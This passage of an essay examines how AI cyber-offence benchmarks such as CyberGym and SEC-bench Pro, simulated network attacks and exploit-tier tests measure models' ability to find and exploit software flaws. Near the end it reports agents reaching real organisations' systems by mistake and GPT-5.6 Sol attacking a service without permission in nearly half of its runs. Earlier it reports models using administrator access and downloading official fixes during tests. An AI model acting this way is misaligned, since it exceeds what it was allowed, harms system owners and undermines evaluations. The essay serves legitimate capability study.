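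Puzzles also leave out much of the work of searching real software. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes puzzle settings as idealised. A puzzle is meant to be solved, so it usually has one intended flaw and little other code. An agent searching a real image library has to read hundreds of functions that have no flaw and decide that each is safe.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, planted flaws in real open-source programs for its AI Cyber Challenge. Each team entered an automated system that had to find and fix the flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, the systems found 54 planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and fixed 43. They also found 18 real flaws that DARPA hadn't planted.

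DARPA could calculate recall only for the planted flaws. The 18 real ones still show that the systems could find flaws the organisers had not planted.

Planting a flaw doesn't rule out help from memory, because a model that has memorised the original code may be able to identify what the evaluator deleted. The evaluator could avoid this by planting flaws in newly written code, but that code would be less like the software people use.

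### Reproducing known flaws: CyberGym

CyberGym contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects, all taken from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes important open-source software. The agent gets the unpatched code and, in the main version of the test, a short description of the flaw. It has to write an input that crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one.

In one task, the description named the function that reads MNG images and explained that it didn't check whether a certain block of data was at least 5 bytes long. The agent found the function and made an image with that block empty, but nothing happened because the program skips empty blocks. When the agent added one byte to the block, the program read past the end of its memory.

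Wang and colleagues also measured how much the hints matter, using GPT-4.1:

| Level | What the agent gets | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The old code | 3.5% |
| 1 | The old code and a description | 9.4% |
| 2 | The same, plus the list of functions running at the crash | 13.1% |
| 3 | The same, plus the fix and the corrected code | 17.1% |

The description alone nearly tripled the score. Level 0 resembles an open search, except that the agent gets credit only for the flaw on the evaluators' list, not for any other real flaw it finds in the same program.

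*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) similarly varies how much help the agent gets. It uses 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. The tasks range from finding a flaw without guidance to exploiting a particular one.

Scores on CyberGym have risen quickly. The best result in the original paper was 22.0 per cent, by GPT-5 on a random sample of 300 flaws. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that by June 2026 GPT-5.5-Cyber had reached 85.6 per cent, Claude Mythos 5 83.8 per cent and GPT-5.5 81.8 per cent. The 1.8-point gap between the top two could be due to chance, even with 1,507 tasks.

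Memorisation might explain part of the rise. Wang and colleagues compared flaws from before and after the knowledge cutoffs of four models and found no significant difference. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7 per cent of the older flaws and 5.6 per cent of the newer ones (p = 0.13), so a sizeable effect is still possible. At level 0, however, it reproduced 5 of the 142 newer flaws, or 3.5 per cent, the same as its rate on the whole set, so memorisation probably contributed little to that model's results. But every flaw in CyberGym was public by 21 April 2025, and the models that now score above 80 per cent may have been trained on the fixes for all of them.

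A high CyberGym score is also weak evidence that a model can find flaws that fuzzing misses, because a fuzzer found every flaw in the set. This design excludes flaws like the old FFmpeg one that Mythos Preview found, which had survived years of fuzzing.

CyberGym also led to the discovery of 34 previously unreported flaws. While trying to reproduce known flaws, agents produced 759 inputs that also crashed the corrected versions of the programs. Wang and colleagues tried these inputs on the latest versions, where 35 still caused a crash, and traced those crashes to 9 new flaws. They then gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the current code of 431 projects, with no description of any flaw, and the two models found 25 more between them.

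### How the rules change a score: SEC-bench Pro

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind the earlier SEC-bench, argues that CyberGym gives agents too much help. CyberGym's descriptions can name the faulty function. Its programs receive input through a narrow entry point built for fuzzing, so an agent can sometimes succeed by changing a few bytes without understanding much of the code.

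Their own test uses 344 known flaws: 103 in V8, 104 in SpiderMonkey (Firefox's JavaScript engine) and 137 in the Linux kernel. The agent is told which source files to examine, what type of flaw to look for and what kind of crash to expect. It has 90 minutes and may not use a fuzzer.

GPT-5.5 did best, succeeding on 201 of the 344 flaws (58 per cent). It solved 77 per cent of the Linux tasks but 48 per cent for V8 and 44 per cent for SpiderMonkey. Lee and colleagues think the browser engines are harder because a program can call the kernel directly, whereas a script must get the engine's compiler into a particular state to trigger a flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has since reported 79.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.4 per cent for Astra.

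Claude Opus 4.6 solved 106 flaws but ran out of time on 208. Among the runs that finished, it solved a larger share than GPT-5.5 on all three targets. The tasks it finished were probably the easier ones, so this doesn't show that it would have beaten GPT-5.5 with more time. Lee and colleagues count the timeouts as failures, which is reasonable because every model had the same 90 minutes.

The grading rule made an even larger difference. Lee and colleagues applied several rules to the same runs and checked the doubtful results by hand. For the 103 flaws in V8, they got these totals:

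| What counts as a success | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The flawed version crashes | 58 | 42 |
| The flawed version crashes and the corrected version exits normally | 18 | 17 |
| A language model attributes the crash to the right flaw, after runs on the flawed, corrected and latest versions | 49 | 23 |
| Manual check | 49 | 23 |

The lenient rule counts crashes unrelated to the flaw. The strict rule rejects correct answers whenever the corrected version stops with a harmless error or still contains a related bug. The two models look equal under the strict rule, although GPT-5.5 had solved more than twice as many as the other model.

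CyberGym doesn't quite apply the strict rule that Lee and colleagues attribute to it. By its own description, it requires only that the sanitizer report no crash in the corrected version, so a harmless error message wouldn't count against the agent. CyberGym's scores are therefore probably less distorted than the table suggests.

Permissions also affected the results. In early runs on Linux, the agents could test their programs as the machine's administrator, even for flaws that an ordinary user can exploit. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 73 flaws of that kind, but when Lee and colleagues replayed its programs as an ordinary user, 49 failed. They then reran the test with ordinary-user permissions, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on 78 of the 98 flaws in the group. The model was evidently able to exploit most of these flaws without administrator access, but had used that access when the test allowed it.

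The early runs also had internet access, and in some of them agents downloaded the official fix. In those early runs, GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux flaws, compared with 106 in the final offline runs. The grading changed at the same time, so the difference doesn't measure how much the downloads helped.

As with CyberGym, the work uncovered new flaws. Two were in V8, and Google paid a $20,000 reward for one of them. Another, in SpiderMonkey, had already been reported.

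### Attacks on simulated networks

Finding a flaw is only one stage of most attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven unsuccessful ones averaged about 18.

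The institute noted that its test network had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real companies often use. The model also faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

Long chains of steps can exaggerate the difference between two models. If a model completes each step 96 per cent of the time, it completes all 32 steps of an attack about 27 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per step, it completes them all about 52 per cent of the time. So a small gain in reliability can nearly double the number of completed attacks. Real steps aren't equally hard, but this effect is a reason to look at the average number of steps completed as well as the number of complete successes.

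These networks usually contain known weaknesses, since the designers have to make sure a route exists. Tests on them can show what an attacker might do with a flaw, but they don't measure whether the model can find an unknown one.

### Exploits without the browser's defences

In Anthropic's best-known comparison between two models, Carlini and colleagues asked both to exploit flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got part of the way in 29 more attempts.

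According to a footnote, these exploits attacked a test program that imitates the part of Firefox that handles web pages, but without the browser's process sandbox and other extra defences. The sandbox limits what that part of the browser can do on the computer, such as which files it can read. In the real browser, an attacker who had taken over the JavaScript engine would normally need another flaw to escape the sandbox.

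The comparison between the models is still fair, because both attacked the same weakened target. But 181 is the number of successful attempts, not the number of different flaws, and none of those attempts was a complete attack on Firefox. The Schneier on Security essay repeats the figure as "181 usable attacks" and doesn't mention the missing defences.

The sandbox would have lowered the scores by an unknown amount. For example, if a model could take over the engine in 50 per cent of attempts and escape the sandbox in 10 per cent, and the two were independent, it would score 50 per cent in a test without the sandbox and 5 per cent in a test with it.

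Anthropic's later experiment with n-days allows a rough comparison. Xiao and colleagues gave models the fixes for 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which they ran outside the browser. Mythos Preview built exploits for eight and Claude Opus 4.8 for two. The researchers also tested the models on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, where a model had to get past the system's defences and turn an ordinary user's access into full control. Mythos Preview again succeeded on eight, but Opus 4.8 on none. The defences probably explain some of the lower success rates, but the models also didn't have the Windows source code, which makes the work harder.

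Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar test with a browser's content sandbox switched off. Astra found a flaw in the JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code, which again fell short of a complete attack.

### Grading crashes without a list of flaws

Anthropic's test doesn't require any known flaws. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once at each of roughly 7,000 entry points in real projects from OSS-Fuzz and graded the worst crash on a five-tier scale. Tier 1 is an ordinary crash, and tier 5 means the attacker fully controls what the program does next.

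Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times and tier 2 about 100 times, but tier 3 only once. Mythos Preview reached tiers 1 and 2 a combined 595 times, and tiers 3 and 4 a handful of times. It reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets.

The size of the gap therefore depends on which outcome is measured. Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as either older model, but it was the only one to take full control of a target, a more important change that a test counting only crashes would have missed.

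This design avoids several problems of CyberGym. The evaluators don't have to decide whether a crash comes from the "right" flaw, and models are unlikely to reach the top of the scale soon. But the ladder can't measure recall, for the same reasons as any search for unknown flaws. It also can't grade logic flaws that cause no crash, and some of the crashes it does grade may be impossible to trigger in the finished program.

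### Do controlled scores predict real discoveries?

Little direct evidence shows that benchmark scores predict how well a model finds flaws in real software. Wang and colleagues call CyberGym a "reliable proxy" for real-world ability because GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 both on the benchmark and in a search of 431 projects, where GPT-5 found 22 new flaws and GPT-4.1 found 7. But with only two models, the rankings would agree half the time even if benchmark scores had nothing to do with discovery. Matching rankings of five models would be stronger evidence, because they would occur by chance only once in 120 times.

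GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have more tests in common. The table combines results from OpenAI and Irregular. ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in a remote target, and CyScenarioBench consists of long attacks with several stages.

| Test | What the model works on | Sol | Astra | Astra's score divided by Sol's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Known flaws in browser engines and Linux | 79.1% | 85.4% | 1.1 |
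| Irregular's short tasks on finding and exploiting flaws | Controlled challenges | 85% | 100% | 1.2 |
| ExploitBench | Known flaws in V8 | 78.5% | 100% | 1.3 |
| ExploitGym | Known flaws | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.4 |
| CyScenarioBench | Simulated attacks | 27% | 59% | 2.2 |
| FrontierCyber | Real software and hardware | 15% | 38% | 2.5 |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Recently published flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% | 7.1 |

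Astra outperforms the other model every time, so the controlled tests predict which model is better on real systems. They are much worse at predicting the size of the gap. The two models score nearly the same on SEC-bench Pro, but Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as the other model on real systems.

Much of this is because Sol already scored 78.5 per cent on ExploitBench, so no model could score more than 1.3 times as high. Memorisation may also have raised both models' scores on older flaws. However, the two ExploitBench scores may not be strictly comparable, because OpenAI describes the recent results in terms of attacks that ran the attacker's code.

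Even FrontierCyber, where nobody plants a flaw or lays out a route in advance, isn't a pure measure of discovery, because in some challenges a model can succeed with a flaw that is already public. Testers also can't grade difficulty reliably in a real search, because they don't know what the model will find, so Irregular had to guess how hard each challenge would be. Sol solved 14 per cent of the challenges labelled Easy, 15 per cent of the Medium ones and 17 per cent of the Hard ones, so the labels didn't predict what Sol would find difficult. They worked better for Astra, which solved 63, 30 and 39 per cent respectively.

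Recent discoveries fit the same loose pattern. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, scored 48.5 per cent on ExploitGym, above Astra's 42.4. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model found 81 unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, after several earlier models had searched the browser. But without a comparable search by Astra, this doesn't show that the higher score predicted the finds.

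A better study would score several models on a controlled test, then give them all the same unfamiliar programs and the same budget. It would be expensive, because people would have to check every finding. Until somebody does it, a low score on a controlled test is some reassurance, provided the testers gave the model enough time and suitable tools, and a high score is a reason to test the model on real software.

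### Choosing the software

In an open search, someone has to choose which programs to examine, and convenience strongly influences the choice. Carlini and colleagues gave four reasons for concentrating on memory flaws: critical software is mostly written in languages that allow them, the easy ones have mostly been fixed, tools can confirm them, and Anthropic's team knew how to exploit them. These reasons are sensible, but two of them concern what the testers can easily check. The results are a poor guide to how the model would do on logic flaws in, say, a bank's payment system.

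Schneier and Lie, whose essay warned that models do best on software like their training data, also criticised how Anthropic distributed access to Mythos Preview. Roughly 50 organisations had access, mainly the makers of widely used software. They could fix their own products first, but hardly anyone with access knew much about medical devices or regional banking systems. Schneier and Lie worried that an attacker who understood such systems could supply the knowledge the model lacked.

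A later test gives some support to that concern. The industrial security firm Dragos put one of OpenAI's models on a mock power plant network and told it almost nothing. According to Dragos's chief AI officer, quoted by Help Net Security, the model identified the industrial equipment and found two zero-days in engineering software that manages data from protective relays, the devices that cut the power when something goes wrong. This is a single success, reported by a company that works with OpenAI, but it shows that unfamiliar software isn't necessarily out of a model's reach. It may also show that fewer people had checked this software.

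A person's choice of target can also make the model's search easier. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz describes how Max Justicz, an engineer with a hobbyist's interest in security, used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a severe flaw that affected Ubuntu servers. He gave the model code in which he had found a bug years earlier and asked for others "as bad or worse". It had an answer in two hours. Justicz hadn't told it where the flaw was, but he had chosen code that he knew had once contained a serious bug.

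### Maintainers, permission and isolation

Searching real software creates work for maintainers, who must read the report of each real flaw and fix the code, while a controlled test creates no work for anyone outside it. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that GPT-6 Cyber flagged 2,308 possible flaws in Linux. OpenAI reproduced 1,726 of them and built exploits for 948. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), the search cost $1.2 million, which is about $700 for each flaw OpenAI reproduced.

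That figure leaves out the maintainers' time. If each of the 1,726 flaws took two hours to review and fix, they would take about 3,450 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. OpenAI also prepares patches, which should reduce this work, but someone still has to check them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in November 2026 that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". ITPro also reports that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month across all software had more than doubled since January.

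The need for legal permission also limits the choice of targets. A tester can usually search open-source code on a private machine without permission, but attacking someone else's running service without it is a crime in many countries. Companies with bug bounty programmes give permission in advance, within limits. Carlini and colleagues followed the rules of such programmes when they searched closed-source products, and they worked offline. Many companies have no such programme, so their software is less likely to appear in published results.

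The tester also has to keep the agent away from systems that aren't part of the test. In several evaluations in 2026, agents reached real organisations' systems by mistake. This can happen in a controlled test as well as in an open search, because the agent's tools are real even when the target isn't. Strict isolation reduces this risk but also rules out some realistic tasks, such as attacking a product that depends on an online service.

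OpenAI now tests whether its models will attack a service without permission. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 48.2 per cent of runs without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. GPT-6 Cyber left it alone in 99.93 per cent of runs without special safety instructions and in all runs with them. These are large improvements, but The Vanguard USA reports that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of one of the summer's incidents. The model may therefore have practised something close to this test, and could behave less reliably in a situation its developers hadn't thought to simulate.
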